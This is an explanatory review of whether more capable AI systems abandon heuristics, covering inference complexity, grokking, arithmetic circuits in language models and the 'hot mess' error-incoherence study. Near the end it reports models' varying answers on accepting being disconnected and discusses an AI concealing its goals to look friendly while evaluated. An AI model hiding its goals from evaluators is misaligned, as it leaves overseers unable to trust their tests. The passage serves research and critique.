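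There are better methods than listing every combination, but complexity theory limits how much they can help. Much of the relevant research concerns Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows connect variables and each variable has a table of probabilities that depends on the variables pointing to it. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for every case of it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

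Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains the result by noting that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose a puzzle has 100 switches and a long list of rules about which may be on together. A network can represent each switch as a fair coin and include a final variable that is true exactly when the coins satisfy every rule. The probability that this variable is true equals the number of solutions divided by 2^100. Anyone who could always calculate that probability quickly could therefore quickly tell whether any such puzzle had a solution.

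Approximate answers are also hard to compute. An estimate within 10 per cent of the true probability would still distinguish a puzzle with no solution from one with a solution, because the estimate would be zero exactly when the true probability is zero. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is NP-hard, even when the answer only has to fall within a fixed margin of the true probability. Under a widely believed assumption, their result also rules out fast randomised methods that usually succeed.

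But these theorems are about the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works for every network, and leave open whether the networks a system encounters in practice are hard. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, note that their hardness result depends on allowing probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. They also found a sampling method that is fast when a change in one variable cannot shift the probabilities of the next too much. The logic puzzle violates this condition, because the switches completely determine whether the final variable is true. Huggins concludes that near-certainty causes the difficulty, and that inference is tractable when the variables are really random.

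A simple structure also reduces the computation needed. Suppose 100 yes-or-no variables form a chain, each depending only on the one before it. A computer can calculate the probabilities for the second variable from the first, then for the third from the second, and so on. This takes about 400 multiplications, whereas listing every combination would take 40,000 years.

A network's treewidth measures how far it departs from this kind of structure. A chain or a branching tree has a treewidth of 1, and the number rises as the variables become more interconnected. The time taken by the standard exact method grows moderately with the number of variables but exponentially with the treewidth. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012) proved in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* that no other property of a network's shape could guarantee fast inference at high treewidth, given a standard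 assumption in complexity theory and a conjecture about graphs that was then unproved. Extra hardware therefore lets a system handle many more variables but only a slightly higher treewidth.

A system can also replace an entangled model of the world with a simpler one. *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014) cites evidence that limiting treewidth does not greatly restrict what a model can express about real datasets, and may improve its predictions on new data. But finding the best-fitting network is NP-hard for any treewidth limit above 1, so a system will often need a heuristic to find the simpler model.

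None of this changes the exact answer. In *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, an imagined defender of exact reasoning compares it to the Carnot cycle, an ideal engine that sets the standard for efficiency although nobody can build one. The comparison is a good reason to keep exact reasoning as a standard, but it doesn't identify the best program for a given machine. Russell and Subramanian suspect, but have not proved, that programs designed to calculate the ideal choice are poor starting points for finding that program.

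### When simple rules win

Some heuristics give better answers than the complex methods they replace, even when computing power is unlimited, a claim closely associated with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. Lieder and Griffiths cite his 2011 review with Wolfgang Gaissmaier for the finding that simple rules using the most important information can outperform procedures that use more data and computation less effectively.

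Investment provides a clear test of one shortcut, which is to put the same amount of money into each available share. The more sophisticated method estimates each share's average return, how much that return varies and how each pair of shares moves together, then calculates the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk. In *Optimal versus naive diversification* (2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared equal weights with 14 such models on seven datasets. No model was consistently better than equal weights on either of two measures of risk-adjusted return, or in the amount of trading it required. They calculated that the sophisticated method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

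The sophisticated method needs so much data because, for 25 shares, it must estimate 25 average returns, 25 measures of variability and 300 measures of how pairs of shares move together. Even one average is hard to estimate accurately. If a share's return typically varies by 20 percentage points from year to year, the average measured over ten years will typically be wrong by about 6 points. Reducing that error to 1 point would take 400 years of data. The method will therefore put too much money into shares that were lucky, and a faster computer won't make the estimates more accurate.

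Equal weights don't always perform best. In China's stock market, for example, sophisticated portfolios have outperformed equally weighted ones even after trading costs, as long as they don't bet on shares falling. In general, the value of a complex method depends on how much reliable data it has.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) gives a more general reason why computing power can't make up for missing data. He argues that a system's predictions depend on its prior, its data, and the accuracy and speed of its calculations. The system can modify itself to calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect, and faster, until it reaches the limits of its hardware. But it can't calculate a better prior without data, and it has to interact with the world to get better data.

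Benthall's argument doesn't fully support his conclusion that fears of a system rapidly making itself superintelligent are misplaced. A system whose calculations are far from perfect could improve a great deal before reaching the limits he describes. It could also learn more from the data it already had, or choose more informative experiments. A chess program can even generate its own data by playing against itself, because it knows the rules, but no system can work out next year's share prices this way, however much computing power it has.

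A very capable investor would presumably recognise how unreliable its estimates were and deliberately use the shortcut of staying close to equal weights. Correcting for unreliable estimates is difficult, though. Several of the models that DeMiguel and colleagues tested were designed to do this, and they did not consistently beat equal weights either.

In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, the philosophers Thorstad and Mogensen apply a similar argument to the long-term effects of actions, about which people often have very little evidence. They argue that it is often rational to use decision procedures that simplify or ignore information about those effects. A more powerful reasoner might forecast some of the effects better, but it would face the same problem with the rest.

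### Could a system choose the right shortcut each time?

In an online discussion about the origins of human values, one participant suggested that people would lie and calculate their personal advantage more often if they had the mental capacity. Such calculation takes a lot of mental effort, and other people can catch someone who does it badly, so sincerely caring about one's friends is a competitive alternative. The participant expected an AI with a much larger "brain" to rely less on such heuristics, though people may also value caring about their friends for its own sake. But they also guessed that at any brain size, the full calculation would be too inefficient for some problems.

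The same participant then suggested that a sufficiently capable mind might have a general process for choosing the right level of approximation in each situation. It would calculate fully when that was worthwhile and use a rough estimate when it was not. The distinction between proper reasoning and shortcuts would then disappear, and both predictions would matter less.

Such a process would itself use computing power. Russell and Subramanian discuss a similar ideal they call metalevel rationality, in which the system finds the best sequence of computations for every decision. They point out that this is often harder than the original problem. If a system has ten options at each step of thought and plans five steps ahead, it has to compare 100,000 sequences before starting on the question itself. The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson proposed that people avoid this by comparing only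 the immediate benefit and effort of each possible next step. Over five steps, that means 50 comparisons, but the method will miss a step that is useful only in combination with a later one. Lieder and Griffiths conclude that even a mind making good use of its resources may need heuristics for choosing heuristics.

A system can save computing time by working out a policy once and using it for many decisions. If finding the policy takes a million seconds of computing and using it saves a hundredth of a second per decision, the system recovers that time after 100 million decisions. A widely used AI system could reach that number. Lieder and Griffiths think that people rarely need to discover a good decision rule on the spot, because evolution and learning have already done most of the searching.

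This makes the general process more plausible, but as a learned policy it would still be an approximation. It would tend to work well in situations like those it was learned in, but might misjudge how much thought an unfamiliar situation needs. Its internal workings could also be messy, and only experiments on trained networks can show whether training tends to make such policies simpler.

### Rivals with the same computing power

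Some problems become harder as the systems solving them improve. If every trader in a market gets a faster computer, each trader has to predict the decisions of more sophisticated opponents. Weather forecasting is different, because a faster computer at a weather centre doesn't make the weather harder to predict.

To know exactly what another program will do, a system may have to run that program or do a comparable amount of work. If the two have equal computing power, this can leave the system with none for deciding how to respond. If the other program is also trying to predict the system, both may be unable to finish. So both will need simplified models of each other, however powerful they are.

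Competition can also raise the penalty for taking time. In the mail-sorting example, where the penalty per second was fixed, doubling the machine's speed made the careful procedure worthwhile. If letters then arrive twice as fast and the penalty for each second of delay doubles, the scores return to 0.70 for the quick procedure and 0.65 for the careful one. The quick procedure is again the better choice, despite the extra computing power, because the demands on the machine grew at the same rate as its speed.

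In some contests, both sides can even do better with limited computing power. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Russell and Subramanian describe a version that lasts for a fixed number of rounds. If the players have unlimited computing power, betrayal is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. But if the players are simple machines whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is also an essentially cooperative equilibrium.

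A system far ahead of all its competitors would face this problem less, but it might still have to predict copies of itself or successors at least as capable.

### Which shortcuts would extra power retire?

A future AI running a parcel company would have no use for a driver's habit of sticking to main roads, since it could calculate the fastest route from a good map and current traffic data. It would also have little reason to keep its delivery estimates close to a first guess, because further thinking would take very few resources compared with driving a van. Extra processing power makes shortcuts like these unnecessary, because they exist mainly to save time on small or simply structured problems with good data.

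The company's other problems are different. When it opens in a new town, it might assume that demand will match the average of similar towns, and only actual orders can improve on that assumption. If hundreds of suppliers depend on each other in complicated ways, it may have to ignore some connections when estimating the risk of a shortage, though more hardware would let it include a few more. When it bids for a contract against other AI-run companies, it would need a rough model of how they will bid and a rule for when to stop thinking and submit an offer.

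No amount of processing power, then, lets a system do without heuristics on every problem, because a system can have enough for one problem and far too little for the next. Someone who found a rule of thumb in the parcel company's software could not tell from that alone whether it was a flaw. They would also need to know what data the system had and how much computation the best alternative would need.

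## Does training replace messy internal methods with clean ones?

Researchers can sometimes work out which method a trained network uses, and in a few small networks they have seen a clean method replace a messy one. The best-known examples involve grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to get unseen examples right.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the inner workings of such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, making 40,000 passes through them, and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every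 training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes, it got almost all of those right too.

### Addition on a circle

The finished network turns each number into an angle. To add 100 and 20, it goes 100 steps around a circle of 113 and then 20 more, which takes it to 7. It gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where a and b are the two numbers and k sets how far around the circle each step goes. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. With k = 1, the answer next to the right one scores 0.998, which leaves almost no margin. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the one next to it about −2.

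To check this account, the researchers removed the five wave patterns from the network's output, and the network did no better than guessing. When they removed everything else instead, its error fell by 70 per cent. Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same method with other values of k.

The researchers then applied these two tests throughout training and found three phases:

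- Memorisation, up to pass 1,400: the network learns the training pairs and makes no use of the circle.
- Circuit formation, from 1,400 to 9,400: its answers to the training pairs depend more and more on the circle method, but its scores on both training and unseen pairs stay flat.
- Cleanup, from 9,400 to 14,000: the weights that held the memorised answers shrink, and performance on unseen pairs jumps.

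The network therefore had most of the general method well before its test results improved, but what remained of the memorised answers outweighed that method on unseen pairs.

### What removed the memorised answers?

Weight decay drove the cleanup. This training setting shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so a weight stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it back up. Memorisation takes more weight for every extra example, while the circle method takes the same amount however many examples there are. Once the circle method worked, the memorised answers did little for the training score, but weight decay still shrank the weights that stored them. Mistakes on unseen pairs could not have driven the change, because those pairs played no part in training, and the network already got every training pair right when cleanup began.

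Whether this happens depends on the penalty and on the amount of data, as Nanda and colleagues found when they varied the experiment:

| Change to the experiment | Result on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| No weight decay | No improvement, and no sign of the circle method |
| 10 or 20 per cent of pairs for training | No improvement within 40,000 passes |
| 60 per cent of pairs or more | Success almost at once, with no long delay |
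| A clock of 53 | No improvement |
| A clock of 53, with five times the weight decay | Success after a delay |
| A clock of 401 | Success almost at once |
| Dropout in place of weight decay, at 20 or 50 per cent | Success after a delay |
| An L1 penalty in place of weight decay | No improvement |

On a clock of 53, 30 per cent of the pairs is only about 840 examples. The researchers suspect that memorising so few examples takes so little weight that the usual penalty doesn't favour the general method. On a clock of 401, the same share is about 48,000 examples, and the network learns the general method from the start.

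Dropout switches off neurons at random during training, while an L1 penalty pushes as many weights as possible to zero. Both discourage complicated solutions, but only dropout produced grokking. The researchers guess that the L1 penalty didn't because it discourages spreading work over many neurons, as the circle method does. If so, a complexity penalty removes a messy method only when its measure of complexity favours the clean one.

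Later analyses also give weight decay a central role. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) identifies it as the dominant force late in training, when test accuracy slowly approaches 100%, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a threshold for the wave patterns to form. But weight decay isn't strictly necessary. Nanda and colleagues cite an earlier study that produced grokking with no explicit penalty, and they suspect that instabilities in training acted as an implicit penalty.

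Grokking is the best evidence that a network can lose a messy method without anyone pointing out the mess. It is weaker evidence that a capable system would correct itself, because people chose the penalty. Without it, the network kept its memorised answers for as long as the researchers trained it, even though those answers were useless for most possible pairs.

Training a model until it groks may not produce a better method. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) compared models before and after grokking and found that they followed identical reasoning paths. Given enough varied examples, models whose training was stopped early did just as well. The experiments covered only models that share weights between their parts, so the result may not hold for ordinary transformers.

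### Arithmetic in language models

A language model learns arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict all kinds of text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four models do arithmetic: Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, Pythia with 6.9 billion, and GPT-J. Each model had to answer problems such as "226 − 68 =" in one step, without written working.

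To find the important parts of a model, the researchers ran it on one problem and replaced a single part's output with its output from a different problem. They counted the part as important if the answer shifted a lot. In the smaller Llama model, the parts they found this way accounted for 96 per cent of its performance. Each layer calculates many numbers, called neurons, which are high for some inputs and low for others. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent of the total, did most of the computation for each operation.

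Simple rules described 91 per cent of these neurons. One neuron, for example, becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. One rule of this kind is not enough to find the answer, but several together can be. For 226 − 68, suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, a second favours even answers, a third favours answers ending in 3 or 8, and a fourth favours answers below 165. Only 158, the correct answer, satisfies all four. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics".

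The researchers tested the idea by switching neurons off. When they switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still got many answers right because other rules supported them. When the researchers switched off neurons for several of the rules that applied to a problem, accuracy dropped much further.

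The bag of heuristics is not memorisation. The smaller Llama model has a single symbol for each number up to 1,000, which allows about half a million addition problems, and about 3,200 neurons handle most of those it gets right. The heuristics also differ from the method children learn at school. They sometimes fail because the neurons give the correct answer slightly too little support, not because the model lacks rules. The problems it got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average than those it got right.

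Nikankin and colleagues found nothing like the cleanup phase when they examined saved copies of Pythia from step 23,000 of its training, the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The model already relied on heuristics at step 23,000. In each copy, the heuristics that lasted to the end accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the total contribution from heuristics. Training added heuristics and dropped some of the less important ones, but no other method replaced them.

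The study has limits. The researchers chose the categories of rules by looking for patterns that people would recognise. Their models also treat a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which hides the digits that the school method works on. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate groups of neurons for different digit positions, across a range of models and several ways of splitting numbers into symbols. It concludes that models do not solve arithmetic merely through heuristics. The two findings are compatible, because the heuristics could be organised by digit position. For example, the neurons for the last digit could follow a heuristic for even numbers.

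In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a similar division of labour when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models, adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the total is around 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer must end in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. This is messier than adding the columns and carrying the one, but neither path is redundant, and a person doing the sum in their head might well do the same. *Language model mysteries revealed* points out that Anthropic's tracing methods capture only part of what happens inside a model, so there may be other paths that the researchers did not see.

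A transformer can learn a cleaner procedure when addition is all it has to learn. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small model on six-digit addition and worked out the algorithm it used. They then copied its weights into a larger model, which they trained on 80 per cent subtraction and 20 per cent addition. The larger model reused the copied parts for both operations. So the design of transformers doesn't force them to do arithmetic by rules of thumb. A more likely reason general models use such rules is that arithmetic makes up very little of their training, and a rough method that is usually right leaves little error for training to remove.

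The same language model may also use clean methods for some tasks and a bag of heuristics for others. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) lists specialised mechanisms that researchers have found, including one for judging which of two numbers is greater, and argues that models can learn general, reusable algorithms.

### Same output, different insides

Two networks can give the same answer to every possible input and still work in very different ways. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and gives its colour, so the picture is a complete record of the network's outputs. Researchers can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture.

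One of their networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose the most interesting of 15 pictures, and the site made new ones by altering the networks behind them. After many rounds, this produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to copy the skull. The two pictures look identical.

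In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's neurons show an irregular patchwork, and the two sides of the skull match only at the final output, after 12 layers. When the researchers varied one weight at a time in the Picbreeder network, one weight opened the mouth and another made the skull wink, but every weight they changed in the trained network distorted the picture meaninglessly.

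"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" calls the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because a single idea, such as symmetry, is split into disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent interfere with each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has one piece for each idea and keeps unrelated ideas apart. The paper hypothesises that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations, in large models as well as small ones.

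They favour an explanation based on the order of learning. The skull's ancestors on Picbreeder were symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull, so later changes built on the symmetry. Gradient descent trained the network directly on the finished picture. A language model similarly trains on calculus and simple arithmetic at the same time, and may develop makeshift arithmetic just for calculus because it has no reliable version to build on yet.

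The skull is good evidence that correct output doesn't guarantee orderly internals, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. The paper compares networks for only three pictures. People chose the Picbreeder images, and people like symmetry, whereas the network trained by gradient descent got no reward for using symmetry internally. Gradient descent may not be the cause of the mess, either. In an earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues describe, evolving networks toward a fixed target picture also produced bloated ones.

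For language models, the researchers rely partly on studies like Nikankin's and partly on examples of odd behaviour. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. GPT-4 gets both right. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show whether GPT-4 has a single method for adding or more fixes for particular cases.

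Ordinary training can also produce orderly internal representations. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes transformers trained to predict sequences that several independent hidden processes generate together. Suppose there are five such processes with three possible states each. A network could track the probability of each of the 243 combinations, or it could track each process separately, which takes only 15 probabilities. The transformers tracked the processes separately, even when they had ample capacity to represent the combinations. But these sequences came from independent processes, and real text doesn't divide so neatly into independent parts.

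Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who helped propose the fractured-representation hypothesis, have since tried to produce tidier networks. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, adds a small second network that is trained to compress the main network's internal activity and then reconstruct it. The main network is penalized for any activity that the small one reconstructs badly, which pushes it towards regular patterns. In networks trained to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, the penalty made the networks' internals visibly more regular and left the picture almost unchanged.

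The penalty also made grokking much faster. On division modulo 97, a network trained with weight decay and the best version of the penalty typically reached 99 per cent accuracy on unseen problems in about one-twelfth of the steps needed with weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the penalty reduced the number of steps more than a hundredfold. These figures leave out the work of training the second network. The researchers have not yet tried the method on large language models, and one version of it is impractical for large sets of inputs. As with weight decay, people added the pressure that produced the tidier method.

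### Do larger models and longer training help?

Larger models seem to keep some kinds of information more separate. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) compared Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights and found that the larger ones kept information about two-word and three-word sequences more distinct. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) studied problems that require an intermediate step, such as identifying a landmark's country to work out which currency is used there. The 27-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2 had a mechanism for finding the intermediate item, while the 2-billion version had only a weak and noisy form of it.

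However, a model could separate information cleanly and still use a messy method. For example, it could represent the two numbers in a sum perfectly but add them with a bag of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues found that the Llama model with 70 billion weights depended on heuristics, just as the one with 8 billion did.

Longer training has mixed effects. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) followed language models after their training error had levelled off and found that they kept developing structure that different examples could share, while their performance on other tasks improved. This resembles grokking, but Pythia kept its arithmetic heuristics through 120,000 further steps of training. Kumar and colleagues doubt that grokking would reliably tidy a large model's methods, because even a small network learning one task needs the right combination of weight decay and data to grok,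 and a large model learns many abilities at once.

More data might help more than more training on the same data. In the clock experiments, the network learned the general method sooner when it trained on a larger share of the pairs, and with enough of them it learned the method straight away. That is encouraging for common subjects such as everyday arithmetic, but less so for new scientific ideas, which have few examples and where Kumar and colleagues expect fractured representations to be most common.

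### Does a messy method matter if its answers are right?

The network that learned to copy the skull gives the right colour for every pixel. If a system's only goal were to draw that skull, its messy internal methods would not make it do any worse, and it would have no reason to change them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues more generally that fractured representations are largely invisible on the usual data and become apparent when someone intervenes in the process the network is modelling.

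Kumar and colleagues expect the damage to appear when a network has to learn something new. If it has separate adding mechanisms for calculus and physics, a better way of adding that it learns from calculus problems won't help with physics, so it might have to learn the same improvement once for each mechanism. They also expect mistakes where training examples are scarce, because the network may not apply a general principle outside the contexts where it learned that principle.

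The evidence for these effects is still indirect. Kumar and colleagues cite studies in which language models did worse at arithmetic in base 9 than in the usual base 10, and in which some models' scores fell when researchers changed the numbers in a well-known set of school maths problems. Fractured representations would explain both results, but so would a lack of practice. A better test would compare how well two language models with equal scores learn a new subject, when one has fractured representations and the other has orderly ones.

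A model that relies on a bag of heuristics is more likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs when those inputs can vary widely. One network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello uses many local rules, such as one for how three particular squares change after a move to a fourth. The board has only 64 squares, and Nikankin and colleagues think heuristics can be enough for such a game. In arithmetic, numbers can be arbitrarily large, and a rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a result of 4,000.

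A clean method has limits too. The network that adds on a circle can add pairs that weren't in its training data, but it has only one input for each of its 113 numbers, so it can't accept the number 200.

An AI that did a company's accounts with a bag of heuristics would have good reason to stop relying on them, because even occasional mistakes could be expensive. But it could send every sum to a calculator instead of reorganising its own neurons, and the heuristics would remain.

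## Do more capable models reason more consistently?

A model can give better answers without its internal methods becoming tidier, so researchers also look for signs of self-correction in models' behavior. They ask a model the same question many times, ask it related questions that should get compatible answers, or give it tasks that would take a person hours. The results are mixed, mostly because the tests measure different kinds of consistency.

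### A survey of smart and coherent things

In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein ran a small survey to test his proposal that smarter agents behave less coherently. Volunteers listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, and this held for living creatures, organisations and AI models.

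The survey's instructions described coherence as how well a single fixed utility function accounts for an entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids undermining itself. These criteria can give different results, since a company that makes phones, maps and films has far more goals than a thermostat, but its divisions don't necessarily work against each other. One commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the post that presented the survey, objected that a thermostat only seems to pursue a goal coherently in a narrow range of situations. For example, it will turn the heating off in a freezing house if someone holds a match to it.

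The volunteers mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledged that people might rate a clever entity as incoherent because they can't follow its plans. The survey is therefore weak evidence about AI models, but it gave him a reason to measure them directly.

### How random are a model's errors?

Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues made those measurements in the summer of 2025. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion weights. For each set of questions, they calculated error incoherence, which is the variance divided by the total error.

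The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of hard science problems, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. They also tried to fix 500 bugs in real software, taken from SWE-bench Verified, and answered questions about their own attitudes, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. In one version of the multiple-choice test, the commercial models gave a probability for every option, so that they could report uncertainty instead of guessing.

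In the software tasks, automatic tests check each repair, and a model scores 1 for each test passed and 0 for each failed. Suppose a model passes a particular test in 18 of 30 runs, for an average score of 0.6. Its squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16, its variance is 0.24, and its error incoherence is 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6. If a better model passes the same test in 27 runs, its squared bias is 0.01, its variance is 0.09, and its error incoherence is 0.9. On any single pass-or-fail test, error incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that improves without becoming perfect always gets a higher incoherence score.

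Over a whole set of questions, the ratio can rise or fall as models improve, so a better model can score as more incoherent. For example, one model might have a squared bias of 0.03 and a variance of 0.03, for a ratio of 0.5. A second might have a squared bias of 0.001 and a variance of 0.009, for a ratio of 0.9. The second model has a sixth of the first's total error and 70 per cent less random error. It scores higher only because the reduction in systematic error is even larger.

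### Longer reasoning, more random errors

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long each model reasoned about them. In every model and on every type of task, errors were more random when the model reasoned longer or took more actions. They call this their most robust finding. Larger Qwen3 models were right more often than smaller ones, but at any given length of reasoning, the larger and smaller models' errors were almost equally random. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run of a question about being disconnected.

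Models think longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, the researchers compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were much more random. They found the same in the software tasks when they divided attempts by the number of actions.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the correlation. Perhaps a short argument can make only answer B look plausible, while a longer one can make B, C or D look plausible. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering. The correlation would still be real, but it would not show that thinking for longer makes a model erratic. When the researchers raised the thinking budget, errors became slightly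 less random in every model except Sonnet 4, which supports this caution.

Hägele and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that random errors accumulate over a long sequence of steps unless something corrects them. That can't be the whole explanation, because systematic errors accumulate too. Suppose each step adds a random error with a variance of 1 and a systematic error of 0.05, always in the same direction. After 100 steps, the variance is 100 and the squared bias is 25, so error incoherence is 0.8. After 1,000 steps, the variance is 1,000 but the squared bias is 2,500, so error incoherence falls to 0.29. For error incoherence to keep rising, either small random errors must lead to larger ones, or the model must correct systematic errors better than random ones.

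The causes of inconsistency may also differ from case to case. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* describes a model that loses track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, one that never looks for information it needs, and one that has all the information but weighs it wrongly. The post predicts that forgetting causes most of the randomness. Researchers could test this by repeating the relevant instruction just before the model decides, but the post reports no results. If the prediction is right, a model with better memory would make fewer random errors without reasoning any differently.

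### Does size make errors less random?

The researchers gave Qwen3 models of different sizes the same MMLU questions and used the length of the largest model's reasoning as a measure of difficulty. Accuracy improved with size at every level of difficulty, and fastest on the hardest questions. On easy questions, larger models' errors were also less random. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as random as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. As size increased, systematic error fell at a similar rate at all levels of difficulty, while random error fell much more slowly on hard questions.

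The pattern was similar on GPQA, and on MMLU for two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The exception was Llama 3 on the hardest MMLU questions, where error incoherence did not rise with model size. The length of a model's reasoning was a better predictor of how random its errors were than its size was.

RobertM reads the same charts differently in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. The errors of larger Gemma 3 models were less random on four of the five groups of MMLU questions and only slightly more random on the hardest group. He regards the upward slopes for Qwen3 as noise and thinks the abstract overemphasizes the settings in which larger models scored as more incoherent.

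One of the paper's authors replied that two of its three comparisons between intelligence and error incoherence show a clear positive relationship. But those two are the opinion survey and an experiment on very small networks. The results for language models are mixed. They show that larger models' remaining errors on hard problems aren't reliably less random, which is a weaker claim than that larger models become more incoherent.

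### Networks trained to imitate an optimiser

The small networks learned to imitate an optimiser, a program that improves a score step by step. This one had to find the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl that curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. Hägele and colleagues recorded 20,000 descents of 4,096 steps each. They then trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million weights to predict the next step from the current position and to write out each number digit by digit.

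In the test, each network started from 4,096 different points and took 2,048 steps, basing each one on where its previous predictions had led. Larger networks followed the correct path for longer and finished closer to the bottom. As size increased, squared bias fell much faster than variance, so error incoherence rose. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

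The smaller networks scored lower because they got stuck once they lost the path, which kept their variance down, not because they reasoned well. RobertM argues that a small network misses the bottom because it lacks the skill to reach it, and that this is little evidence about an AI that skilfully pursues the wrong goal.

The networks always output the digit to which they assigned the highest probability, so a second run from the same starting point would have been identical. The variance in this experiment therefore comes from differences between starting points, whereas in the language models it comes from differences between attempts at the same question.

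RobertM also doubts that such results apply to far more capable systems. The author who replied to him expects trends measured in small systems to predict the behaviour of superintelligent ones better than thought experiments do, because trends in total error have often continued from small models to large ones. That record is a good reason to take measurements seriously, but it covers only total error, and there is no comparable record for the proportion of error that is random.

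### The argument over the word "incoherent"

Much of the criticism appeared on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI alignment, and concerned the name of the measure. In ordinary English, an incoherent reasoner contradicts itself or works against its own goals. A high ratio of variance to error does not imply either. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses at random plays as well as possible against a skilled opponent.

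The ratio also carries very little information about what a model does when it succeeds. An agent that completes the same task in 99 of 100 runs has an error incoherence of 0.99, even though it almost always achieves its goal.

One researcher agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The researcher also named two other kinds of coherence that the team had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are related. *From drift to hot mess failures* adopts the narrower term and attributes much of the dispute to people using one word for several things.

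Hägele and colleagues then changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" in the paper and revised their blog post. They had originally concluded in the post that scale does not imply "supercoherence", but now claim only that it does not imply more coherent errors. They still suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for, but now call their results "a piece of evidence" for this. They also explain that their method needs a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can reveal about hidden goals.

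RobertM objected that the paper overlooks an AI that deliberately conceals its goals. The author replied that such an AI would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, so its errors would count as bias. In a reply to another commenter, RobertM suggested that such an AI could look incoherent but friendly while researchers were measuring it. This point is convincing because the ratio includes only errors made during the test.

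### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

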